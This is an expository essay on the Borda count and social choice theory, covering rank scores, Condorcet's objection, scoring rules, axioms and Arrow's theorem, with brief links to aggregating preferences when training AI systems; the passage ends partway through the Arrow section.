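# Combining the conflicting preferences of several agents by adding up rank scores

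## The problem of conflicting preferences and the simplest rank-based answer

The Borda count is a method for choosing one option on behalf of several agents who disagree about which is best. Each agent ranks the options from first to last, each place in the ranking earns a fixed number of points, and the option with the most points wins. An agent is anyone or anything whose preferences count towards the decision, whether a person, a program acting for a person, or an AI system. An option is anything the group can choose, such as a candidate for a post, an action, an answer to a question, or a policy (a rule that determines what an AI system does in each situation). The method is named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda and belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences, votes or judgments into one decision.

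### Why a group needs one objective

Suppose five agents must choose one option from A, B and C. Three of them like A best and two like B best. An agent deciding alone would take its favourite, but the group can't take everybody's favourite, so the decision-maker needs a standard for judging which options are better for the group. This standard is usually a group objective, a function that gives every option a number. The decision-maker then chooses the option with the highest number.

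Majority votes on pairs of options do not always produce a consistent group ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet, a contemporary of Borda's, discovered this problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* illustrates it with a group in three equal parts. One third prefers x to y to z, another third y to z to x, and the last third z to x to y. Two thirds of the group then prefer x to y, two thirds y to z, and two thirds z to x, so whichever option the group picks, two thirds of its members prefer a particular alternative. Point totals cannot form a cycle like this, though they can tie, as all three options do here under the Borda count.

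Pareto optimality is a test that requires no trade-off between agents. An option passes if no other option is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one. If all five agents prefer B to C, then C fails, because choosing it over B would make everyone worse off. But if some agents like A best and others like B best, both options pass, so the test doesn't settle the cases people argue about.

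### Why the agents' utilities do not simply add up

An obvious group objective is the sum of the agents' utilities, where a utility is a number for how good an option is for one agent, on that agent's own scale. Here are some invented utilities for the five agents:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three agents | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Each of two agents | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Total for all five | 30 | 32 | 10 |

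B wins by two points. Suppose we double the utilities of just one of the first three agents, so that it values A at 20 and B at 8. The total for A rises to 40 and the total for B to 36, so the group switches to A.

That agent still prefers A to B and B to C. It also makes the same choices under risk, preferring a coin toss between A and C to getting B for certain. The toss is worth 5 on average against 4 for B on the old scale, and 10 against 8 on the new one. An observer could therefore offer the agent any number of gambles without learning which scale is right.

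Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, object to adding up reward functions, the numerical goals AI researchers use to describe what an agent wants. One can infer from an agent's behaviour a reward function that explains it, but cannot distinguish that function from any other obtained by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. Adding a constant doesn't affect which option has the highest total, since it changes every total by the same amount, but multiplying one agent's function can.

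Economists call preferences ordinal when they consist only of an order, such as A over B over C. Cardinal preferences also include the relative sizes of the gaps, for instance that the first three agents' gap between A and B is one and a half times their gap between B and C. Temperature scales similarly preserve relative differences. Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature, but if today's rise was twice yesterday's in Celsius, it was also twice yesterday's in Fahrenheit.

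Even with complete cardinal information about each agent, the sum of their utilities is meaningful only if we also know how one agent's unit compares with another's. Otherwise, we cannot tell whether a gain of 6 for one agent is larger than a gain of 5 for another. This is an interpersonal comparison of utility, and neither agent's choices can establish it.

Kenneth Arrow, whose work in 1951 gave social choice theory its modern form, held that comparing different people's utilities "has no meaning". Amartya Sen drew nearly the opposite lesson from Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule using only rankings can meet five plausible-looking conditions at once. Sen concluded that rankings contain too little information for social decisions, and that a planner comparing whole states of society may need comparable measures of welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that relying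 on rankings alone is easier to defend for a voting method than for a planner's judgment of social welfare.

There is reason to be wary of adding up utilities even without going as far as Arrow. People often compare welfare sensibly, as when they judge that one person's broken leg is worse than another's missed bus. But in a group decision, someone has to set the exchange rate between agents' utilities, and each agent has a reason to argue for a rate that favours it. If an agent is a program whose utilities are numbers its designer chose, there may be no everyday knowledge to guide the comparison. One solution is to rescale all the agents' utilities to a common range, but keeping only their rankings is simpler.

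### The Borda count in a group of five

An option's rank score from one agent is the share of the other options that the agent places below it. With three options, the scores are 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0 for last. The Borda count adds up each option's rank scores from all agents, with equal weight, and picks the option with the highest total. Doubling an agent's utilities does not change its ranking, so its rank scores stay the same.

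The three agents who like A best rank the options A, B, C. The other two rank them B, C, A.

| Option | From the three agents ranking A, B, C | From the two agents ranking B, C, A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 3 |
| B | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3.5 |
| C | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1 |

B wins, although three of the five agents put A first. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning an option that a majority prefers to each other option in pairwise comparisons. It beats both B and C by three to two.

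B comes out ahead because no agent ranks it last, while two agents rank A last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support, and mention the classic complaint that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. Whether B is the better choice for these five agents depends on information the rankings leave out, such as how strongly each agent feels. B is a poor compromise if the three care enormously about getting A and the other two barely mind, but a good one if those two would find A intolerable.

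### Borda's memoir and Condorcet's objection

Borda, in *On elections by ballot*, set out to show that the candidate with the most votes is not always the one the electors prefer. He imagined twenty-one electors, of whom eight vote for A, seven for B and six for C. A wins an ordinary vote. Yet all thirteen of the others prefer both B and C to A. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a weaker third. He next filled in the rest of the rankings: of the eight who put A first, seven put C second and one puts B second, and everyone else puts A last. The rank scores are then 8 for A, 10.5 for B and 13 for C, which exactly reverses the order of first-place votes. (Borda himself gave 3, 2 and 1 points and arrived at 37, 42 and 47, which comes to the same thing.)

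He defended spacing the points evenly with an argument from ignorance. An elector who places B between A and C has given no reason to think B is closer to one than to the other, so the two steps should count the same. He defended counting every ballot alike by appealing to the supposed equality of the electors. I think most readers will find the argument from ignorance weaker, since not knowing where B lies between A and C is different from knowing that it lies halfway.

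Borda also worked out how much first-place support guarantees that an option wins. With three options, more than two thirds of the electors must put it first. With four, the share is more than three quarters, and with m options it is more than (m − 1)/m. In the group of five, only three fifths put A first, which is too few. The ballots also follow the pattern Borda identified as least favourable to A, in which everyone who puts A first puts B second, and everyone else puts B first and A last. If a fourth elector had put A first, A would have been certain to win. Once there are as many options as electors, only unanimity is enough. Borda remarked that this might justify the custom of a northern nation (Poland, according to the Academy's summary of the memoir) of electing its king unanimously.

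Borda's memoir is in the French Academy of Sciences' volume for 1781, which the Academy printed in 1784. *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents* (Brian, 2008) traces the sequence of events in the Academy's records. Condorcet announced a book on voting on 14 July 1784, and Borda read his paper a week later, apparently to establish priority. Borda claimed to have presented the ideas in 1770, but historians have found no trace of this in the archives. Condorcet, who edited the Academy's publications, put the memoir into the volume then in press. Nicolas Cusanus had already proposed a variant of the method in the fifteenth century. According to the biography *Jean-Charles de Borda*, the Academy adopted the method for its own elections around year VI of the revolutionary calendar (1797–98) and apparently gave it up by year VIII under Bonaparte's influence.

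Condorcet's 1785 book credits an unnamed "celebrated Geometer" with a very simple method that avoids many faults of ordinary elections, then gives a case where the method goes wrong (Barnett, *The French Connection*). Young (1994) retells the case in *Optimal Group Decisions*, with eighty-one voters and candidates called Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 votes to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, so Peter is the Condorcet winner. But Paul has the higher rank score, 54.5 to Peter's 50.5. Changing the points would make Peter win only if second place were worth more than first. Condorcet argued that the points mix up votes comparing Peter with Paul and votes comparing either of them with Jack, so the result rests on "irrelevant factors".

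The same complaint applies to the group of five. B overtakes A only because of C, which all five agents rank below B but only three rank below A. On Condorcet's view, what the agents think of C has no bearing on whether A or B is better for them. A defender of Borda can answer that it has some, because two agents place C between B and A while the other three rank A and B next to each other, which is weak evidence that the two care more about the difference. The evidence is weak because it depends on which options happen to be available to rank between A and B.

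The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the mathematician Donald Saari's different defence of the Borda winner, Paul. Thirty of the eighty-one ballots form a perfect cycle, with ten for each of three rankings, and three more form a cycle in the other direction. Saari cancels each cycle because it treats the candidates symmetrically. Of the forty-eight voters who remain, twenty-eight prefer Paul to Peter and twenty prefer Peter to Paul. The argument depends on this cancelling, which someone who trusts pairwise majorities will reject because two thirds of the voters in the larger cycle prefer Peter to Paul. The dispute is still open. Saari and Michael Dummett have argued for the Borda winner, and Mathias Risse and Steven Brams for the Condorcet winner.

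### Preferences and guesses

Borda and Condorcet disagreed partly because they had different problems in mind. Barnett explains that Condorcet treated a vote as a judgment on a proposition such as "A is better than B", with "better" meaning better for the common good. Voters can be wrong about that, and Condorcet wanted the procedure most likely to reach the truth. Borda wrote mostly about the electors' wishes, but he also wrote about the candidates' merit and never fully separated the two.

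Young distinguishes disagreement over values, which calls for a fair compromise, from disagreement caused by error, which calls for pooling the judgments into the best estimate. The members of a central bank's board, for example, may all want the same rate of growth and disagree only about which interest rate will produce it. A member's track record should then affect the weight of its vote. If two members have been right 90 percent of the time and three others 60 percent, the best estimate comes from giving each of the two about 5.4 times as many votes as each of the three. Track records have no such role when agents want different things, because preferring one option to another is not a mistake, and collecting more votes brings the group no closer to a correct answer.

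The same five ballots can favour different options under the two readings. Suppose five engineers cast them to judge which of three designs is safest. Each engineer has the same better-than-even chance of ordering any pair correctly, and all the judgments are independent. The ranking most likely to be correct is A, B, C, because it agrees with 11 of the 15 pairwise judgments, while B, A, C agrees with 10. If every order was equally likely beforehand, the design most likely to be safest depends on how accurate the engineers are. It is B if they are right 55 percent of the time and A if they are right 70 percent of the time. This calculation doesn't apply to conflicting preferences, because agents who want different things have no accuracy to measure.

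The fact that the agents have preferences does not by itself show that the Borda count is the right way to reconcile them. Young argues that the ranking with the most pairwise agreement is also the best compromise between values, since it is a kind of median of the individual rankings. For the group of five, that ranking again puts A first.

Developers face this distinction when they train language models on human feedback. They ask people to compare pairs of answers and use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores the language model's outputs and guides its training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this approach treats the people as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. That works well on tasks where people largely agree. Where their values differ, fitting the scores means resolving the conflict by some rule, which the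 developers have chosen whether or not they meant to. Alamdari and colleagues make the same distinction between their own problem, in which the agents' goals really differ, and earlier work that assumed every agent's reward function was a noisy copy of one true function.

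## How a rank becomes a score between 0 and 1

Suppose an agent ranks m options. The option in k-th place has m − k options below it, out of m − 1 other options, so its rank score is

(m − k)/(m − 1).

Each step down the ranking lowers an option's score by 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of options, so with five options the scores are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2014) write the Borda count in this form in *The Application of Differential Privacy for Rank Aggregation*. Many other authors give m − 1 points for first place and 0 for last, which multiplies every total by m − 1 and leaves the winner unchanged.

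### The score as a probability

An option's score between 0 and 1 is the probability that the agent prefers it to another option drawn at random. If the agent ranks an option k-th out of m, then m − k of the other m − 1 options rank below it, so this probability is (m − k)/(m − 1).

An option's total divided by the number of agents is the chance that a randomly chosen agent prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. In the group of five, where three agents rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, the total for B is 3.5, or 0.7 per agent. Two fifths of the agents prefer B to A and all of them prefer B to C, and the average of these two shares is 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C. The Borda winner is therefore the option with the highest average share of the vote in pairwise votes against the others.

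"At random" here means that every other option is equally likely to come up. More generally, each option can be given a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the score is the total weight of the options the agent likes less. Statisticians call this a cumulative distribution. It is like an exam percentile, which gives the share of candidates with a lower mark. This method also works when there are infinitely many options, as with the policies of an AI system, which Alamdari and colleagues weight by volume.

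The weights have to be assumed, because the agents' preferences don't determine them. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, defines a generalised Borda score for any set of weights. An option's score is the total weight of the options ranked below it plus half its own weight. In the group of five, B wins if C has more than one fifth of the total weight, and A wins if C has less. With equal weights, C has one third, so B wins.

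Nehring proposes weighting each option by its share of first places, but does not claim that this is ideal. The weights are then 3/5 for A, 2/5 for B and 0 for C, and A wins by 2.7 to 2.2. The advantage is that C, which every agent ranks below B, no longer affects the choice between A and B. However, when weights depend on the rankings, an option can lose because it gained support, which cannot happen with equal weights. Suppose 52 agents rank A, B, C, another 24 rank B, C, A, and the last 24 rank C, B, A. B wins with about 55 points to A's 51. If the last 24 agents now move B up to first place, C loses all its weight and A wins by 51 to 49. Nehring accepts this result, arguing that a change in preferences can be a good reason to change the weights.

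Equal weights don't determine which options to count. Feld and Grofman's *Borda count in n-dimensional issue space* shows that someone who controls the set of options can influence the winner.

### Why the steps are equal

A ranking doesn't show how strongly an agent prefers each option to the next, but the formula makes all the gaps equal. In *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice*, Caragiannis, Frank and Roy (2025) give two sets of utilities that fit the ranking A, B, C: 1, 0.2 and 0, and 1, 0.8 and 0. With the first set, a lottery with equal chances of all three options is worth 0.4 and B is worth 0.2, so the agent prefers the lottery to getting B for certain. With the second set, the lottery is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.8, so the agent prefers B. With the rank scores 1, 0.5 and 0, both are worth 0.5, so the agent would be indifferent.

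A more exact version of Borda's argument from ignorance treats the utilities as unknown numbers with a known probability distribution. Suppose an agent's utilities for m options are independent draws, each uniform between 0 and 1. The draws divide the interval into m + 1 gaps with the same average length. If m + 1 points are placed at random around a circle, the gaps between them have the same average length by symmetry. Cutting the circle at one of the points and straightening it gives the interval, with the cut point at both ends and the other m points as the draws.

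Each gap therefore has an average length of 1/(m + 1). The k-th best option has m + 1 − k gaps below it, so its expected utility is

(m + 1 − k)/(m + 1).

With three options this gives 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Rescaling the expression to run from 0 to 1 gives the rank score, (m − k)/(m − 1). Under these assumptions, the option with the highest total rank score also has the highest expected total utility, given the rankings.

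Three works derived results about voting rules from this, each in a slightly different form. They compare the Borda count with other scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place and add them up.

- Weber, in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, assumed independent uniform utilities in 1978 and found the Borda count asymptotically the best scoring rule, by a measure Weber called effectiveness. With many candidates it is essentially as effective as any voting system.
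- Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, allowed any continuous distribution with a finite mean, as long as every agent's utility for every option is an independent draw from it. For any number of agents and options, the rule with the highest expected average utility, given the rankings, is a scoring rule. The score for each place is the expected utility of the option in that place, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For uniform utilities this is the Borda count.
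- Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, in *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, a 2012 conference paper with a journal version in 2015, dropped the requirement that one agent's utilities for different options be independent. The distribution only has to treat the options symmetrically, and the agents have to be independent of each other. The best of all rules that use rankings is again a scoring rule with expected utilities as scores, and for independent uniform utilities it is exactly the Borda count.

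These results answer the complaint that equal steps are arbitrary, but they assume that all the agents draw their utilities from the same distribution. A gain of 0.1 then has to mean the same for each agent, which is the kind of interpersonal comparison that rankings were supposed to avoid. If one agent's utilities ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, its steps should be twice as large as everyone else's. The argument is therefore useful only to someone who thinks such comparisons make sense but doesn't know the agents' utilities.

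The symmetry assumption is also strong. It makes every ranking equally likely for every agent, which rules out options that are generally popular or unpopular. Boutilier and colleagues call the model unrealistic, and then fit the scores to a sample of agents' utilities instead. In their tests on simulated preferences and one real data set, both the fitted scores and the plain Borda count came close to the best achievable total utility on average.

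### When the steps should be unequal

Uniform utilities make poor, middling and excellent options equally common. An exponential distribution makes low utilities common and high ones rare. With three options and an average utility of 1, the expected utility of an agent's last choice is 1/3. The second choice is expected to be worth 1/2 more than that, and the first choice another 1 more. This gives 11/6, 5/6 and 1/3 from best to worst, and rescaling gives the second choice a score of

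(5/6 − 1/3)/(11/6 − 1/3) = 1/3.

In the group of five, A still gets 3 points. B gets 3 × 1/3 = 1 point from the three agents who rank it second and 2 from the others, so A and B tie. If second place earns s points, B gets 3s + 2 and wins only if s is greater than 1/3. B wins under the Borda count because that method assumes a second choice is worth more than a third as much as a first choice, when a last choice is worth 0.

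The steps between ranks become very uneven as the number of options grows. If utilities are exponentially distributed, the expected gap between k-th place and the next place down is 1/k, so with ten options the step from first to second is nine times the step from ninth to tenth.

Apesteguia and colleagues prove a general version. The largest steps between scores belong at the top of the ranking if the probability density falls as utility rises, as it does here, and at the bottom if the density rises. In the second case most options are good, so an agent's top few choices will be about equally good and it matters more to avoid the bad ones. For example, if the density rises in a straight line from 0 at utility 0, the middle of three options should score 4/7. A bell-shaped distribution calls for large steps at both ends of the ranking, and a polarised one, where agents love or hate most options,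 calls for large steps in the middle. With only three options, the middle one scores 1/2 under any symmetric distribution.

The right scores also depend on what the group is trying to achieve. If utilities are uniform and the group cares only about its worst-off member, the approximate solution that Apesteguia and colleagues derive raises the middle of three scores from 1/2 to 3/4. If the group cares only about its best-off member, the middle score falls from 1/2 to 1/4. For the group of five, the first aim favours B and the second favours A.

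### Other score vectors

A score vector is the list of points for first place, second place and so on. Plurality, the ordinary vote for one candidate, gives 1 point for first place and nothing for the rest. Approval of the top k gives 1 point to each of an agent's first k options. Harmonic scores are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and Nauru uses them to elect its parliament. The table applies several vectors to the group of five, each rescaled to run from 1 to 0.

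| Score vector | First, second, last | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Harmonic | 1, 1/4, 0 | 3 | 2.75 | A |
| Expected exponential utilities | 1, 1/3, 0 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Borda | 1, 1/2, 0 | 3 | 3.5 | B |
| Approval of the top two | 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 5 | B |

The harmonic scores are supported by an argument that Boutilier and colleagues use in analysing worst cases. Suppose each agent's utilities are never negative and add up to 1. The option in k-th place can't be worth more than 1/k, because the k − 1 options above it are worth at least as much. An option's harmonic total is therefore the largest total utility it could have, given the rankings. The rank scores and harmonic scores can disagree because the former estimate an average and the latter give an upper limit.

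Another argument for equal steps doesn't involve utilities. Suppose one option beats another in a majority vote and also does better than it against every third option. Nehring shows that the Borda count is the only scoring rule that then never picks the second option. For example, suppose six agents all rank D second and arrange A, B and C around it in the six possible orders. D beats each of the others by four votes to two, while A, B and C all tie with each other. Borda scores add up to 4 for D and 2.67 for each of the others. Plurality can't pick D, because no agent puts it first. Harmonic scores also put D last, with 3 points against 3.17 for each of the others.

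A different property favors plurality, namely that options failing the Pareto test never affect the result. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 1997) lists a theorem that singles out plurality by combining this property with a few basic fairness and consistency conditions. The Borda count lacks the property, as the group of five shows, because C fails the Pareto test but B would lose to A if C were removed. No score vector has both properties, so the choice between equal steps and plurality depends partly on which property seems more important.

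### Ties

When an agent likes two options equally, the usual treatment, which Chebotarev and Shamis describe for paired comparisons, counts the tie as half a win for each. An option's rank score is then the share of the other options ranked below it plus half the share tied with it. If an agent puts A first and B and C joint last, A gets 1 and B and C get 0.25 each, the average of the scores for second place (0.5) and third place (0). An agent who is indifferent between all the options gives each of them 0.5 and has no effect on the outcome.

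This treatment makes approval voting a special case of the Borda count. If each agent only divides the options into acceptable and unacceptable ones, every acceptable option scores m/(2(m − 1)) more than every unacceptable one, however many options the agent accepts. The option acceptable to the most agents therefore wins. With three options, an agent who accepts only A gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0.25 and 0.25, and an agent who accepts A and B gives them 0.75, 0.75 and 0, so the gap is 0.75 in both cases.

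### Incomplete rankings

Agents often stop ranking before the end of the list, especially if it is long. *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (2020) describes two ways of adapting the Borda count to these incomplete rankings. One gives every unranked option zero, and the other gives each of them the average score of the unfilled places. A third possibility is to assume the agent hasn't compared an unranked option with any other, and to count each missing comparison as half a win for both options.

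The choice can decide the result. Suppose the three agents who like A best rank only A, the other two still rank B, C, A, and a sixth ranks C, B, A.

| Treatment of unranked options | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | A |
| Average of the unfilled places | 3 | 3.25 | 2.75 | B |
| No comparison made | 1.5 | 4 | 3.5 | B |

Under the second treatment, the three short ballots give B and C 0.25 each. Under the third, they give every option 0.5, including A, because a ballot with only one name on it contains no comparisons. As a result, B wins easily under the third treatment instead of narrowly, as it does under the second.

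The right treatment depends on why the agent left the options out. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (2024) defines a truncated vote as one that ties the unranked options below all the ranked ones. Under that definition the average is right, since it is the rule for ties, and zero understates how much the agent likes the unranked options as a group. But in *Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots* (2026), a voter may prefer an unranked option to a ranked one, and both zero and the average would then penalise the preferred option.

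Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, consider agents whose preferences really are incomplete. A person might prefer a newspaper's app to Facebook for news, and Facebook to Gmail for keeping in touch with friends, but have no view on whether the newspaper's app is better than Gmail. They treat a ballot as a set of pairwise comparisons and ask how much each comparison should count. Suppose one grader ranks three of twenty essays, making 3 comparisons, and another ranks all twenty, making 190. If all comparisons have equal weight, the second grader gets over sixty times the first's total weight. If each grader has one vote to divide equally among their comparisons, each of the first grader's comparisons counts over sixty times as much as each of the second's.

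Each weighting follows from a different principle. Equal weight per comparison is the only weighting that always respects the majority on a pair of options that no agent compares with anything else. If agents who each make one comparison, all compatible with each other, must be able to pool their ballots without changing the outcome, then the weighting has to divide one vote equally. Both weightings give the Borda count when every agent ranks every option and the group needs a single winner, so they conflict only when some agents make fewer comparisons than others.

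## Adding the scores with one equal vote per agent

The Borda count adds up every agent's rank score for an option. With n agents, and with sᵢ(x) standing for agent i's rank score for option x, the total is

S(x) = s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + sₙ(x).

Computing this total from pairs of options instead of from agents makes many properties of the rule easier to see.

### The total as a sum of pairwise votes

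Agent i gives x a score of 1/(m − 1) for each other option that it ranks below x, where m is the number of options. Take one of those other options, y, and count only the points that x earns by ranking above it. Every agent who prefers x to y contributes 1/(m − 1), and the others contribute nothing. If N(x, y) agents prefer x to y, then x earns N(x, y)/(m − 1) points against y. Adding up the points against every other option gives

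S(x) = (sum of N(x, y) over all y other than x) / (m − 1).

The total is therefore the number of votes x gets in pairwise contests with all the other options, divided by the number of contests. In the group of five, three agents rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A:

| | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Sum | Total rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
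| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 | 1 |

*A further characterization of Borda ranking method* (Nitzan and Rubinstein, 1981) compares adding up rank scores to a tournament. Each agent's preferences decide the results of one round, in which every option plays every other, and the option with the most victories across all rounds wins. The method works even for an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because it needs only comparisons between pairs of options.

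An option's margin against another is its own votes minus its opponent's. The two numbers of votes add up to n, so x's votes against y equal half of n plus half the margin. The formula then becomes

S(x) = n/2 + (sum of x's margins) / (2(m − 1)).

Every margin counts as a plus for one option and an equal minus for another, so the margins add up to zero and the average total is n/2. A Condorcet winner has a positive margin against every other option, so its total is above average. A Condorcet loser, an option that loses every pairwise contest, has a below-average total and so can never win. Plurality can elect a Condorcet loser, as it does in Borda's example with twenty-one electors.

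A Condorcet winner can still lose, because another option's total may be further above average. In the group of five, the average total is 2.5. A's margins of 1 and 1 bring its total to 3, while B's margins of −1 and 5 bring its total to 3.5. Borda in effect counted the votes an option gets across all its pairwise contests, whereas Condorcet counted the contests it wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with twenty-one voters and four candidates. C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, for a total of 38 votes. B loses to C by one vote but beats A by 13 to 8 and D by 21 to 0, so B has 44 votes and wins.

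### The majority objection

The obvious objection to the result in the group of five is that A lost even though three agents ranked it first. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same five rankings, with colours as the options, to criticise a common method of training language models, which in effect applies the Borda count. They argue that when a majority ranks one answer first, the model should give that answer.

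If there are many options, one can lose even when much more than three fifths of the agents rank it first. Suppose that ninety agents out of a hundred rank A first and B second among twelve options, while the other ten rank B first and A last. A gets 90 points, but B gets 90 × 10/11 + 10, or about 91.8, and wins.

A defender of the Borda count can reply that its winner gives the ninety agents their second choice out of twelve, whereas A would give the other ten their last. The ninety lose one step each, or 90 in total, while under A the ten would lose eleven each, or 110 in total. In the group of five, B is likewise a compromise that nobody ranks last. Suzuki, Moretti and Ruellé (2026), in *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking*, recall a more exact version of this defence, which Farkas and Nitzan proved in 1979. The Borda winner is the option that needs the fewest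 swaps in total between neighbouring options to reach the top of every agent's ranking. In the group of five, B needs three swaps, A needs four and C needs eight.

The theorem describes the compromise helpfully but gives it little independent support. Each swap raises an option by one step, so counting swaps is the same as counting the points an option lacks. Someone who doubts that the ten agents' eleven steps are worth eleven times one step will also doubt that all swaps should count equally, and no one can settle this from the rankings.

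Suzuki and colleagues also show that the compromise property can help to define the Borda count when people are ranked by the results of their teams, so that the same person can appear at several places in one ranking. In their example, Alice, Bob and Charlie publish papers together and separately in three journals of different quality. If a paper's score is the number of journals ranked below its own, Bob beats Alice by 7 to 5. If it is the number of papers in lower journals minus the number in higher ones, Alice beats Bob by 11 to 8, because Bob's three papers in the weakest journal lower his score. The two methods always agree on ordinary rankings. When people can appear more than once, closeness to unanimity, a weak form of consistency and two further conditions single out the first method. One of those conditions is that extra papers in the weakest journal make no difference.

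### Young's axioms

In 1974, Young listed conditions, or axioms, that a fair rule might have to meet, and proved that the Borda count is the only rule that meets them all. His theorem was about choosing winners, and Nitzan and Rubinstein proved a close counterpart for complete group rankings. The table gives Young's four axioms in their ranking form. To show what each axiom excludes, it also gives a rule that violates that axiom but meets the other three. The first three of these rules follow examples by Nitzan and Rubinstein.

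| Axiom | Requirement | A rule that violates only this axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Renaming the options renames them in the result and changes nothing else | With three options, double the distance between A's total and the average |
| Faithfulness | A group of one agent gets that agent's own ranking | Put the option with the lowest total first |
| Consistency | If two separate groups both rank x at least as high as y, so does the merged group, and strictly higher if either group does | Rank options by how many others they beat or tie in majority votes, and use rank scores only to break ties |
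| Cancellation | If every pairwise vote is a tie, all the options tie | Use the harmonic scores 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on |

Two familiar requirements are not listed because they follow from these four. One is unanimity, which means that if every agent prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y. This rules out choosing C in the group of five. Faithfulness guarantees unanimity for each agent alone, and consistency preserves it as agents are combined.

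Anonymity means that the result doesn't depend on which agent submitted which ranking. It rules out dictators and extra votes for favoured agents, and it follows from consistency and cancellation. Nitzan and Rubinstein show that under these two axioms the result depends only on the margins, which are the same whoever submitted each ranking. Suppose instead that two groups had identical margins, but the first ranked x above y and the second did not. Reversing every ranking in the second group reverses its result, so x is then at least level with y. If the two groups merge, x must rank above y by consistency. But the merged group's margins are all zero, so x and y must tie by cancellation, which is a contradiction.

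The cancellation axiom makes the steps between ranks equal. Another theorem of Young's shows that a rule that is consistent and treats all agents equally and all options equally must be a scoring rule, possibly with further scoring rules to break ties. If one agent ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A, every pairwise vote is a tie, so cancellation requires all three options to get the same score. If first place is worth 1 point, second s and last 0, then A and C get 1 point each and B gets 2s, so s must be 1/2. Longer examples show that the steps must also be equal when there are more options. Faithfulness ensures that higher ranks earn more points.

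Consistency is a strong axiom, and accepting it means accepting much of the case against Condorcet. It requires that if two branches of an organisation both choose B, the whole organisation also chooses B, which seems reasonable. In a perfect cycle, equal numbers of agents rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, so treating agents and options equally makes all three options tie. Consistency then implies that adding such a cycle to any group doesn't change the group's choice. Saari's argument relies on this step, which a believer in majority votes rejects. In Condorcet's example with Peter and Paul, no sensible choice of points elects Peter, the Condorcet winner, so a rule can't always satisfy consistency and also elect every Condorcet winner.

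One response to the majority objection is to use the rank scores to eliminate options in stages. The Baldwin rule removes the option with the lowest total, recalculates the scores for the remaining options and repeats. The Nanson rule removes every option whose total is average or below at each stage. Both rules elect A in the group of five, since C drops out and A then beats B by three to two. Goto and Nakada (2026) study the whole family of such rules in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*. They prove that a rule in this family elects every Condorcet winner if and only if it never removes an option with an above-average total. Using rank scores repeatedly can therefore avoid the majority objection, which applies to adding them only once.

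The drawback is that no rule in the family satisfies consistency, as Goto and Nakada prove. In their example, a group of six has three agents who rank A, B, C, two who rank B, C, A and one who ranks C, A, B. C has the lowest total and drops out, and A beats B by four to two. In a second group of twelve, the rankings form a perfect cycle and all three options tie. When the groups merge, C again drops out, but B now beats A by ten to eight. The second group adds the same amount to each total, so it doesn't change which option drops out first, but eight of its agents prefer B to A, which is enough to make B win once C has gone. Goto and Nakada replace consistency with a weaker axiom that covers only the next elimination: if both groups would remove an option now, so would the merged group.

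Chebotarev and Shamis list a theorem by Young and Levenglick about the rule that picks the ranking with the most pairwise agreement, which puts A first in the group of five. This rule is consistent in its choice of whole rankings, though not always in its choice of winners. The axioms therefore show that a group has to decide whether to preserve agreement about winners or agreement about rankings when groups merge, but not that majority rule is incoherent.

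### Arrow's theorem and irrelevant alternatives

Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a group ranking. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, states it with four conditions, taking for granted that the result must be a ranking. If there are at least three options, no rule satisfies all of these:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
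- Pareto principle: if every agent prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: no agent's preferences always decide the group ranking regardless of everyone else's.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each agent ranks x against y.

The Borda count meets the first three conditions but violates the last. Suppose the two agents in the group of five who rank B, C, A switch to B, A, C. They still prefer B to A, so no agent has changed how it ranks those two options against each other. But A's total rises from 3 to 4 while B's stays at 3.5, so A wins instead of B.

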